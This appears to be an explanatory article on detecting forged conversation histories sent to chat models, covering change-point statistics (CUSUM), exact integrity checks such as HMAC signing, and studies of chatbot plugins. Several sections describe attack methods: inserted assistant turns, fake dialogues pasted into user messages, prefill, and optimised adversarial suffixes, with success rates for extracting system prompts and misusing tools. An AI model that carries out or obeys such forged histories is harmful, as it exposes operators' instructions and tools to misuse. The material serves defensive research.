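# Detecting manipulated conversation histories with change-point and anomaly detection

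## Conversation histories and the statistics of change

Detecting manipulated conversation histories means deciding whether the transcript a chat model receives matches the conversation that took place. A chat model is a language model that answers messages in a dialogue. It produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It keeps no memory between replies, so the software around it supplies the whole conversation again before each one. Anyone who can alter that copy can change what the model treats as the earlier conversation, for example by replacing one of its refusals with a promise. A *forged history* is a transcript in which someone other than the stated author invented, edited or inserted earlier messages.

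An application that keeps a trustworthy copy of every message can detect manipulation by comparing the transcript with that copy. Statistical detection is for cases where the detector has only the transcript, or the model's internal computations over it. One approach, change-point detection, looks for the point where the text's statistical properties change. Statisticians have studied this problem since the first half of the twentieth century, originally for factory inspection. Its use on language models is recent, and researchers have mostly tried it on related problems such as adversarial suffixes (strings that an attacker optimises and appends to a request to defeat the model's refusals). Few experiments have tested it on forged histories.

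### How an application rebuilds the transcript

When a customer asks an airline's chat assistant about a refund, gets an answer, and then asks how long the refund will take, the airline's application sends all three messages to the company that runs the model through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents its Messages API as stateless by default, so the caller sends the full history with each request and continues the conversation by adding the latest reply to the list as an assistant message. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless" and has developers pass earlier turns back as alternating user and assistant messages.

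The server then joins the list of messages into a single text, with a tag before each message to mark the speaker and separators to mark where each message ends, as Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. The customer sees separate turns, but the model predicts what comes next in this text as it would for any other document.

A role label is the part of a message that names its speaker. The common labels are "system" or "developer" for the operator's instructions, "user" for the person typing, and "assistant" for the model. A message labeled "assistant" is an *assistant turn*. The labels also set priorities, with developer and system instructions taking precedence over the user's. The OpenAI reference describes assistant messages only as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions".

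The model cannot check whether it wrote the text under the assistant label. Its weights, the numbers set during training, don't change between requests, so writing a sentence leaves no trace in them, and it has no log of its past outputs. The label is also part of the input, and whoever assembled the request chose it. Only indirect evidence remains, namely whether the words under the label look like words this model would have produced.

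Some providers will store the conversation themselves. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* contrasts an older interface, where developers manage the history by hand, with a newer one that can chain a request to a stored earlier response. Storing the history this way limits who can edit it, but doesn't give the model a memory. In the OpenAI forum thread *Responses API*, a developer quotes the documentation as saying that all earlier tokens in the chain are still billed as input. A stored conversation can also begin with fabricated messages, because OpenAI lets developers load initial items into it, up to 20 at a time, including assistant messages.

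Providers guard the model's reasoning more closely than its visible replies. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the thinking blocks of several recent Claude models, which hold intermediate reasoning, work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. In other accounts, the API drops them without an error. The rule for ordinary text is much looser. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns need not come from Claude and that developers can use "synthetic assistant messages".

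### Four ways to forge a history

Forgers differ in which parts of a conversation they can change. Wei and colleagues distinguish people who call the API, and so can set the whole history, from people who type into a web page and control only their current message. People who gain access to an application's storage are a third group. Distinguishing four kinds of manipulation is useful because they leave different amounts of evidence in different places.

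An *edited stored message* is a genuine message that someone has partly changed. The change can be made by anyone with access to the database or to a browser that holds the history, and researchers have found website chatbots that accept a history straight from the visitor's browser. The entire forgery might be deleting the word "not" from an assistant turn about drug doses. In that case, the rest of the message is still the model's *own text*, meaning text the model generated, so a statistical detector has at most a handful of tokens to work with.

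An *inserted assistant turn* consists entirely of *foreign text*, meaning text written by a person or another model. The forger writes a complete reply, labels it as the assistant's and places it among real messages, for instance to make it look as if the model agreed to something it would have refused. This kind of manipulation is easier to detect because there is a full message to examine and its start and end are known.

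A visitor to a well-built web page can do neither of these things, but can paste a *fake dialogue inside one user message*, imitating the layout of a transcript with invented lines for both speakers. The application's records stay correct, since they show one long user message. But in the merged text, only formatting separates that message from the turns around it, and Wei and colleagues point out that models work out who is speaking partly from meaning, not by strictly parsing the tags. Filtering the official tags out of user input therefore does not prevent this attack.

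A *prefill* is text that someone else places in an assistant turn and that the model then continues or treats as its own. In the simplest case, the transcript ends with an unfinished assistant turn. In a harmless example from an older Anthropic reference, a user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, the developer supplies the opening words of an answer up to a bracket, and the model adds the letter. An attacker can supply the opening words of compliance in the same way. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog entry from a maker of software for AI agents, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support a prefill at the end of the conversation. Complete synthetic turns earlier in the transcript remain possible.

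All four also have harmless versions. Developers write synthetic assistant turns to show a model the format they want, and they shorten old messages to save space. A detector may therefore correctly flag text under an assistant label that the model didn't write, even when there was no attack.

### Quantities that a detector can measure

At each position, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. For example, after "The capital of France is", a model might give 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "Lyon". With natural logarithms, the surprisal is then about 0.11 if "Paris" follows and 2.30 if "Lyon" does.

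*Entropy* measures the model's uncertainty about the next token and equals the expected surprisal under the model's predicted probabilities. In the example it is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.33, whichever city then appears. Entropy at a given position depends only on the tokens before it, so if a forger swaps one word, the surprisal changes at that word, but the entropy can change only from the next position onwards.

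*Perplexity* is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their average surprisal is ln 4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model assigning equal probability to four tokens at each step. Because it is an average, perplexity dilutes short disturbances. If a transcript of 200 tokens has an average surprisal of 2 and a forger replaces ten of them with tokens that average 4, the perplexity of the whole transcript rises from 7.4 to 8.2, which an ordinary change of subject could also cause. Methods that track position exist largely to avoid this dilution.

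*Activations* are the vectors a model computes internally for each token. Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, computes a vector of 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these vectors as input. A researcher might train one to distinguish tokens in user messages from tokens in assistant turns.

Two figures describe how well a detector performs. The *false-positive rate* is the share of genuine conversations that it flags, so 20 flags among 1,000 genuine conversations make a rate of 2%. *AUROC* is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen benign case. If two attacks score 5 and 3 and two benign transcripts score 4 and 1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing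 methods because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but for the same reason it is a poor guide to how often a detector will flag genuine conversations in use.

### From a likelihood ratio to CUSUM

Suppose a detector receives a stream of numbers, one per token. Up to some unknown position, called the *change point*, they come from a distribution f₀, and afterwards from a different distribution f₁. The oldest method, the Shewhart control chart of the 1920s and 1930s, raises an alarm when the current measurement falls outside fixed limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that it can be unacceptably slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier measurements. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements.

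The evidence in a single observation x is its *likelihood ratio*, f₁(x)/f₀(x), which is how much more probable x is after the change than before it. Taking the logarithm turns products into sums:

s(x) = ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ]

Basseville and Nikiforov's *Change Detection Algorithms* builds the whole subject on the fact that the average of s is negative before the change and positive after it. A running sum of s therefore drifts downwards through normal data and turns upwards at the change.

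If the detector knew where the change might have occurred, it could add up s from that position and compare the sum with a threshold. It does not know, so it takes the starting position that gives the largest sum, and counts the total as zero if every possible sum is negative. That sounds expensive, since the number of candidate positions grows with every token. In fact one number is enough. The best starting position after n observations is either the same as it was after n − 1, or, if the total from there has fallen below zero, the detector does better to forget the past and begin again. Hence:

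Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + s(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

This is *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

The simplest case is a shift in the mean. Suppose the observations are normally distributed with variance 1 and their mean moves from 0 to 1. The two densities differ only in their exponents, so s(x) = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2, which simplifies to x − 0.5. An observation counts as evidence of a change if it is closer to the new mean than to the old one. The 0.5 is the *slack*, the amount subtracted at each step so that ordinary fluctuation does not build up. Without it, the average step before the change would be zero instead of negative, and the total would reach any threshold much sooner by chance.

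Here is the calculation for six observations and a threshold of 3.

| Position | Observation x | x − 0.5 | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The alarm comes at the sixth value. The total was last at zero at the second value, so the estimated start of the change is the third. No single value is remarkable, since a standard normal variable exceeds 2.0 about once in 44 draws. The total crosses the threshold because four fairly high values occur in a row.

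Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply the same recursion and the same rule for locating the onset to language models. The recursion takes token entropies as input, rescaled by the median and spread of the entropies in the system prompt. They tested the method on adversarial suffixes, not on forged histories. For a forged history, the onset estimate would be useful in itself because it would direct a reviewer to the suspect message.

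### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides showed

A low threshold catches changes quickly but also produces false alarms. Page measured this tradeoff with two averages: the number of observations until a false alarm when nothing ever changes, and the number needed to detect a change that is present from the start. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace how later work turned his practical scheme into a theory.

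If no change has happened, the product of the likelihood ratios from any fixed starting position onward has an expected value of 1 at every step, so the probability that it ever reaches e^h, causing a false alarm, is at most e^(−h). CUSUM in effect starts one such test at every position and raises an alarm as soon as any of the products reaches e^h. *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (Lorden, 1971) uses this construction, and one of its theorems implies that the mean run to a false alarm is at least e^h.

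Delay depends on how fast evidence arrives after the change. The average amount per observation is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of f₁ from f₀:

D(f₁‖f₀) = the average of ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] when x comes from f₁

D is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The total has to climb from zero to h at an average of D per step, so the *detection delay*, the number of observations between the change and the alarm, is roughly h/D. For the shift from 0 to 1, D is the average of x − 0.5 when x has mean 1, which is 0.5. A threshold of 9.2 then guarantees a mean of about 10,000 observations between false alarms (e^9.2 is roughly 9,900) and gives a delay of about 18.

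Lorden judged each rule by its worst-case delay, which is the longest average delay over all possible change points and all possible observations before the change. He proved that when γ is large, no rule with a mean run of γ observations to a false alarm can have a worst-case delay much below ln γ / D, and that CUSUM achieves this bound. *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986) removed the restriction to large γ, showing that CUSUM is the best possible rule by Lorden's criterion when its threshold is set to give exactly the required mean run.

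The worst-case standard suits forgery better than it suits most industrial uses. Veeravalli and Banerjee report a later result of Moustakides that Lorden's measure is the detection delay when an adversary watches the observations and uses them to choose when the change occurs. A forger who reads the transcript and then decides where to begin the forgery is in that position. But the forger also chooses the words and so influences f₁, which the adversary in the theorem cannot do.

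Small shifts take longer to detect. For normal observations with unit variance, D is half the square of the shift. If foreign text raises the measured quantity by half a standard deviation instead of a whole one, D falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and the delay at the same threshold rises from 18 observations to about 74, which is longer than many assistant turns.

The guarantee on false alarms is also weaker than it looks, because it limits how often they occur per token rather than per conversation. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes this point about a different task, detecting the token at which a model begins to make things up. A generated text of about 120 tokens gives the detector about 120 chances to raise a false alarm, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per text requires an average of roughly one per 10,000 tokens. Longer transcripts are more likely to trigger a false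 alarm. At that same average, nearly one in five genuine conversations of 2,000 tokens would trigger at least one.

### Where text departs from the theory

The classical results assume independent observations, but neighbouring tokens share a topic, a sentence and an author, so their surprisals and entropies rise and fall together. In the extreme case where every observation arrives twice, CUSUM counts each piece of evidence twice. A threshold of 9.2 then works like one of 4.6, and the guaranteed run before a false alarm falls from about 10,000 observations to about 200.

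In principle, the method can be extended to dependent observations. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe an extension by the statistician Tze Leung Lai in which f₀ and f₁ give the probability of each observation conditional on all the earlier ones, and the bound of e^h on the mean run still holds. Language models produce such conditional probabilities for tokens, so a detector that compares two explicit models of the text can use the extension directly. A stream of entropies has no ready-made conditional densities. Alshaalan and Rodrigues expect benign entropies to stay near their baseline only "up to dependence and finite-sample effects", and they set their threshold from labelled examples instead of from the formula.

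The other assumption that fails is that f₁ is known in advance, as it may be when a factory engineer knows how a worn drill changes the width of a hole. Nobody knows in advance how a forger will write. Forged text might have higher surprisal under the model than the model's own text, lower surprisal if it consists of stock phrases, or about the same if the forger had the same model write it. The recursion above catches only upward shifts, so a detector that has to catch both kinds must keep a second running total for downward shifts.

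Statisticians have several ways to handle an unknown f₁. Lorden estimated the size of the shift separately for every candidate starting position and used the best-fitting value, which loses no detection speed in the limit of rare false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that this version has no simple recursion like CUSUM's, so the computation grows with the length of the text. Lorden and Moshe Pollak later proposed schemes that need less computation because they estimate the shift from past observations only. These methods still need a family of distributions that contains the true one. A cruder and more common choice is to fix the slack at half the smallest shift worth catching and accept slower detection of shifts of other sizes.

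Itkin's measurements give an idea of how much a wrong guess can delay detection. Using 33 features per token, and allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens, he calculated a lower bound of about 1.3 tokens on the delay in detecting the onset of a hallucination. A CUSUM that assumed independent normal distributions for the features took 41 tokens. A recurrent neural network that learned its score from labelled data took 11 to 13 on the onsets it caught, but it caught fewer than a third of them. He also proved that any score other than the true log-likelihood ratio (or a rescaled version of it) is slower than the bound by a measurable factor, which was 4.5 for his network. He attributes a further factor of two to timing, because successive scores are strongly correlated and the alarm comes before they settle into the long-run behaviour that the formula assumes. These figures don't apply directly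 to forged histories, since they come from hallucinations and the bound relies on the same questionable normal model. But the network's improvement over the CUSUM depended on labelled data, which would be hard to get for a forger who has not yet struck.

Two further mismatches are specific to conversations. The first is that f₀ changes within a genuine transcript. The text moves from a terse question to a long answer, from English to computer code, or from one speaker to another, and each move can shift the average surprisal. Suppose the detector assumes a mean of 0 before the change, but the true mean of a genuine passage is 0.6. Each token in that passage then adds 0.1 to the total on average, and W will typically pass 9.2 within a hundred tokens even though nobody has tampered with the transcript.

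The other is that CUSUM assumes f₁ persists until the alarm, whereas genuine text resumes after the last token of an inserted assistant turn. With a shift of one standard deviation, a forged reply of twelve tokens adds about 6 to the total, which is less than the 9.2 needed for an alarm. The genuine text that follows then lowers the total.

A *density-based anomaly score* does not require a description of tampered text. The researcher fits a probability distribution to activation vectors from normal data and measures how improbable each new vector is under that distribution. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others.

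## Forged histories in website chatbots, and exact integrity checks

An application doesn't need statistical detection if it can check the transcript against its own copy of the conversation. Many websites skip this check even though they could do it.

### Chatbots that trust the visitor's browser

Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, studied 17 plugins that let a shop or a local government add a chatbot to its website without building one. They found traces of the plugins' code on 10,417 sites in an August 2024 snapshot of the public web. They then installed each plugin on their own test site and inspected the traffic between browser and server.

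Some plugins store the conversation on a server or with the model provider between messages. Eight others, installed on about 8,000 of the sites, stored it in the visitor's browser, which sent back some or all of the history with each new message. None of the eight checked that the returned history was genuine, so a visitor could rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies or add new ones. With seven of the eight, a visitor could also add higher-priority system messages. Site owners were unlikely to notice, because the plugins' dashboards didn't flag forged messages and kept showing the original greeting even when the visitor had replaced it. There were fewer exposed chatbots than sites, though. In a spot check of 200 sites from the full list, only 125 had a working chatbot.

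The researchers then tried the flaw on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin, aiming to make each chatbot disclose its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites. Asking after inserting a forged assistant message worked on 55%, and a forged system message did about as well. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of forgery because the forged messages were also worded more persuasively than the plain request.

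Kaya and colleagues separated the two effects in a laboratory experiment. They set up 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as sales assistants for a water-bottle shop, and put the same unwanted instructions either in an ordinary user message or in a separate message labelled as the assistant's. They ran each combination ten times. The table gives the average number of successes out of ten, first with a basic system prompt and then with a hardened one that forbids work outside the chatbot's role.

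| Unwanted behaviour | Basic prompt, user message | Basic prompt, forged assistant message | Hardened prompt, user message | Hardened prompt, forged assistant message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the system prompt | 2.8 | 4.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Writing code for the visitor | 1.0 | 5.9 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Misusing a connected messaging tool | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

Kaya and colleagues report a three- to eightfold advantage from forging, but this varies a lot by task. Hardening the prompt stopped all the user-message attacks in the first two rows, but forged assistant messages still succeeded nearly four times in ten. For the messaging tool, the average advantage was less than twofold, although Claude Sonnet 4 went from no misuse in ten runs to misuse in all ten.

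The forged messages in these tests were blunt instructions labelled as assistant messages, so they would probably stand out from a shop chatbot's usual replies. Forgeries that imitated those replies would be harder to detect. The study measured what forgery can achieve but did not test any statistical method for detecting it.

In October 2024 the researchers reported the flaw to the makers of all eight plugins, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, had moved the history to its own server by December. A second maker replied that some workflows depend on modifying messages. Its plugin still accepts forged histories but now logs a warning when it detects them. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the study came out.

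### Storing the history or signing it

The most direct fix is to store the history on the server. When a visitor opens the chat, the server creates a random conversation identifier and ties it to that visitor's session. The browser then sends only the identifier and the new message. The server checks that the identifier belongs to the session, loads the history from its own database, and adds the new message under the user label, whatever label the browser supplied. It then calls the model and saves the reply. Any edits the visitor makes to the copy on the screen never reach the model.

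An operator can also let the model provider store the conversation. Kaya and colleagues suggest OpenAI's Threads, which OpenAI has since replaced with Conversations. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes a similar feature in beta, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request, which may be too short if a customer has to look for an order number.

Storing the history on a server protects it only from people who can't access the stored copy. MITRE's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes intruders who use a victim's login tokens to edit or delete saved chats. Chat programs often load the history only when the user opens a conversation, so the victim may not see the change.

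The alternative is to leave the history in the browser and make any change to it detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and altering one character gives a completely different fingerprint. By itself this is no protection, because a visitor who edits a message can also compute the new fingerprint. The server therefore mixes in a secret key that the browser never receives. NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008), a US federal standard, defines the usual way of doing so. Applied to a conversation, the procedure has four steps:

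1. For every message, whether from the visitor or the model, the server computes a tag from the secret key, the conversation identifier, the message's position, its role label, its text and the tag of the previous message.
2. The server sends the tag to the browser along with the text.
3. With the next message, the browser returns the whole history and all the tags.
4. The server recomputes each tag, starting from the first message, and refuses the request if any of them differs.

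Suppose the airline's assistant wrote that a fare is not refundable, and the visitor deletes the "not". The tag the server computes for the edited sentence won't match the one the browser returned, and the visitor can't compute the correct tag without the key.

The other inputs to the tag prevent splicing. If the tag covered only the text, a visitor could copy a genuine "Yes, we can do that" from one conversation and place it after a different question in another. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do on a user's behalf, ties each user message to one user and one session. It also adds a timestamp and a random number that the server accepts only once, which stops anyone from resending a captured message. One-time numbers work for new messages, but they would make the server reject an honest history, since the browser resends the old messages at every turn. For histories,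 the position and the previous tag prevent messages from being reused out of place. *aiAuthZ* also fixes the exact byte layout of the data before hashing, because one stray space would otherwise cause a mismatch.

A visitor can still drop the last few messages and return a shorter history in which every tag is valid. The server can detect this by remembering the latest tag, but people also go back to earlier points for honest reasons. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *VCT* that users edit old prompts, regenerate answers, delete chats and write from several devices at once, so it may not be clear which history is the true one. Their system links each question-and-answer pair to the previous one by hash and records an edited prompt as a new branch, leaving the old branch in place. The user and the server both sign a fingerprint of the whole account, so that neither can secretly rewrite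 it alone. The records are intended for courts and auditors, who currently have to trust a company's own logs. For 21 KB of text, the security data added only 0.9% to the storage.

### What the harness study measured

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested exact checks on histories they had forged. They built a test harness that runs every defence through the same conversations, and ran 3,249 sessions with three model families (Gemini, GPT and GLM) and eight families of defence. In one attack, the model answers four basic arithmetic questions. The harness then replaces the stored fourth answer with a statement that 1 + 1 = 1, and continues the conversation to the fifteenth turn to test whether the model accepts the claim.

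The simplest defence stores a hash of the history after each turn and compares it with a newly computed hash before the next turn. It caught the edit in all 126 edited sessions with a Gemini model and all 126 with a GPT model, and raised no false alarms in 600 unedited sessions. Any changed byte changes the hash regardless of the model, so these runs mainly confirm that the software around the hash works.

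Four older defences did much worse. They were designed to detect prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads), not edits to stored messages. They caught 10% of the history edits and flagged between 35% and 50% of the harmless sessions, because they react to phrases such as "peer-reviewed" that also appear in ordinary conversation. Each false-positive rate comes from only 20 sessions, so a measured 35% is compatible with a true rate from 18% to 57%. Even at 18%, false alarms would outnumber detected forgeries wherever forgeries are rare.

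The study's coverage theorem applies to attacks that make a single change in one place. If the attacker changes the stored history, comparing hashes always detects it. If the attacker plants outside material, such as a retrieved document, checking the document's recorded origin detects it, provided the forgery is visible in that record. Neither check raises an alarm when the part it covers is unchanged. Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is true by definition, because they classify each attack by the place it has to change. They also give what they call an informal argument that no filter can detect malicious instructions in the current message without also flagging some legitimate ones.

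A second theorem covers attacks that split a false premise into individually harmless fragments and deliver them through genuine messages or documents. Every hash matches because nobody altered anything. In 120 sessions using this approach, none of the checks raised an alarm. With one construction of the attack, the Gemini model accepted the premise in 19.5% of turns when there were three fragments and in 34.1% when there were ten, while the GLM model accepted it in 17.7% with six. Another construction, based on forged reasoning, never worked on either model.

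The 126 out of 126 result also depends on the attacker leaving the stored hash alone. When the attacker edited the history and then replaced the hash with one for the edited version, the check missed all 20 attempts. A keyed hash would resist this as long as the attacker couldn't use the key. The median turn also took 12% to 14% longer with the checks on, exceeding the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance. Hashing takes microseconds and some of these delays ran to seconds, so most of the difference probably has another cause.

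It is also unclear how much harm the check prevented. Even with no defence, the Gemini model accepted the planted claims in only 0.1% to 3.6% of turns and the GLM model in 2.5% to 5.6%. A false statement about arithmetic under the assistant label seems to have little effect on a model. The forged messages in the plugin study, which carried instructions, had far more effect.

### What a hash cannot settle

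A valid tag shows that a message is the one the application recorded, but not that its contents are honest. A fake dialogue typed inside a user message passes the check because the visitor did send that message. Text filters are a weak substitute. Giovanny and colleagues tested two that look for forged system notices inside user messages. The filters cut the model's acceptance of a false premise to about 1% of turns or less. But when the researchers reworded the notice as plain sentences, the model accepted the premise in about half of the turns with or without the filters.

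An attacker who takes over the application can make it sign anything. Giovanny and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee, and no scheme that trusts the application can protect against it.

The third case is the model provider, which receives histories from thousands of developers and holds none of their keys. A provider could sign its own model's replies and verify them on return. Anthropic does something similar, but only for the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a signature field in each thinking block that contains an encrypted copy of the reasoning. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the field is also used to verify that Claude generated the block. More recently, Anthropic began to check what comes before the block too, and the API returns an error if the developer has changed the system prompt, the tools or the earlier messages. This is meant to stop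 people from editing a conversation so that Claude prints its hidden reasoning, which they could then use to train another model.

The check falls well short of authenticating transcripts. It applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Developers can also choose to have the affected thinking blocks removed, and the edited history then goes through.

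A provider that rejected every assistant turn its model hadn't written would break a lot of ordinary software. Besides the worked examples that developers write, such turns have several legitimate sources:

- Software replaces the older part of a long chat with a summary. Anthropic expects this to be the most common reason for honest developers to run into its new check.
- A user switches models halfway through, and the new model receives the old one's replies under its own label.
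- The owner of a website writes the greeting that the chatbot appears to open with.
- Four of the 17 plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study insert passages from the website under the assistant label, so the transcript attributes product descriptions to the model.

An application can tag all of these itself, and its own check will go on working.

### What is left for statistics

The main users of statistical detection are therefore model providers, which receive histories from developers, and investigators who suspect that an attacker has taken over the application itself. Even developers whose applications keep perfect records may want to use statistics to look for invented dialogue inside a single user message.

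Change-point and anomaly detectors will mostly miss one-word edits, which a hash catches every time. When a whole reply has been inserted, a detector may be able to show that the model probably didn't write it. Deciding whether that reply is a forgery or a developer's worked example takes information from outside the transcript, such as the developer's account of how the application builds its prompts.

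## CUSUM on token entropy

CPD Online, a change-point detector that Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented at ICML in 2026, runs a CUSUM over token entropies. They tested it on adversarial suffixes in single user messages, not on forged histories. Detecting a suffix is similar to detecting a fake dialogue pasted into a message, though, because in both cases the text changes character at an unmarked point.

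### From entropies to an alarm

The detector has to know what entropy is normal for a given model in a given application. It takes the system prompt as its reference, since the operator wrote that text and every request contains it. The model computes next-token probabilities for the whole input anyway, so the entropies need almost no extra work. There are five steps:

1. Compute the entropy at each token of the system prompt and take the median, μ.
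2. Take the distance of each of these entropies from μ, find the median distance (the *median absolute deviation*), and multiply it by 1.4826. For normally distributed data the result, σ, estimates the standard deviation. A small minimum value prevents division by zero.
3. Standardise the entropy H at each token of the user message: Z = (H − μ) / σ.
4. Feed each Z into the CUSUM recursion with slack k: W = max(0, previous W + Z − k).
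5. Raise an alarm when W reaches the threshold h, and trace the onset back to the last zero.

Suppose a system prompt has seven tokens with entropies of 0.3, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.5, 2.9 and 6.0. The median is 2.0 and the median distance from it is 0.8, so σ is about 1.2. The ordinary mean and standard deviation would be 2.4 and 1.8, because the extreme value raises both. A nine-token user message then arrives. The threshold is 4 and the slack is zero.

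| Token | Entropy H | Z | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.1 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| 9 | 3.2 | 1.00 | 4.50 |

The second token has the highest entropy in the message, but the next two values are low and bring the total back to zero. From the fifth token onwards every value is moderately high, and the total triggers the alarm at the ninth. The total was last at zero at the fourth token, so the estimated onset is the fifth.

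The main experiments also use a slack of zero, so the total tends to rise by chance as a text gets longer. Alshaalan and Rodrigues illustrate the detector with a threshold of 43.9. If the standardised entropies of genuine text were independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, fewer than 0.1% of 150-token texts would reach that threshold, compared with about 10% of 500-token texts and about 65% of 2,000-token texts. Conversation histories are often that long, so applying the detector to them would require adding slack or restarting the total at each message.

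### Results on optimised suffixes

The first optimised suffixes were easy to detect. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) swaps tokens to make a harmful answer more likely, without keeping the text readable. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) computed perplexity over windows of ten tokens and flagged any prompt with a window above a fixed limit. This *windowed perplexity* filter caught every GCG suffix in their tests, because a short window doesn't average a few unlikely tokens with a lot of ordinary text. It also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions.

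Fluent text is harder for such filters to detect. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined a perplexity filter against instructions planted in retrieved documents. It worked on unreadable strings but poorly on readable text. Newer suffix attacks are designed to be readable. For example, AutoDAN chooses tokens from left to right, balancing fluency against effectiveness, and AdvPrompter trains a small model to write the suffixes.

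Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 attacks from five such methods, including GCG, each made up of a harmful request and a suffix. They compared these with 1,012 benign prompts, half from a multilingual set of questions and half from a general set of instructions, chosen to match the perplexities of the fluent attacks. As intended, perplexity over the whole prompt could not separate the attacks from the benign prompts, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 on the six models tested.

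Their main measure is *F1*, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. When half the prompts are attacks, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Whole-prompt perplexity also scored 0.67 on every model, so the figures below are best compared with 0.67 rather than 0. For windowed perplexity, the table shows the highest F1 among five window sizes for each model.

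| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | CPD Online, F1 | CPD Online, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Alshaalan and Rodrigues set each threshold on four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times. CPD Online's lead in F1 is larger than the standard deviation of its own score across the five tests only on the two LLaMA-2 models. All six models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current systems.

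On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that triggered CPD Online did so inside the suffix. The rest were benign prompts, and CPD Online never raised an alarm in the request before a suffix. The share inside the suffix was lower for windowed perplexity, at 17% to 46%, partly because its windows often straddled the boundary between the request and the suffix.

This is a less demanding test of location than it seems, because the harmful requests are about a sentence long and the total has little chance of reaching roughly 44 before the suffix begins. But a forged turn might come after thousands of tokens of genuine conversation. The percentages also describe where the alarm came, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues don't report how close the traced-back onset was to the true start of the suffix.

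### How many benign prompts it flags

The main results don't include a false-positive rate, but it follows from the numbers for LLaMA-2-7B. Let N be the number of prompts that CPD Online flagged. Of these, 79.55% were attacks and 20.45% were benign. F1 can also be written as twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the sum of all flagged prompts and all attacks:

0.818 = 2 × 0.7955 N / (N + 1,012)

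Solving for N gives about 1,071, so the detector caught about 852 of the 1,012 attacks (84%) and flagged about 219 of the 1,012 benign prompts (22%). These figures are approximate because the F1 is an average over five tests, while the trigger shares come from a single threshold for the whole benchmark.

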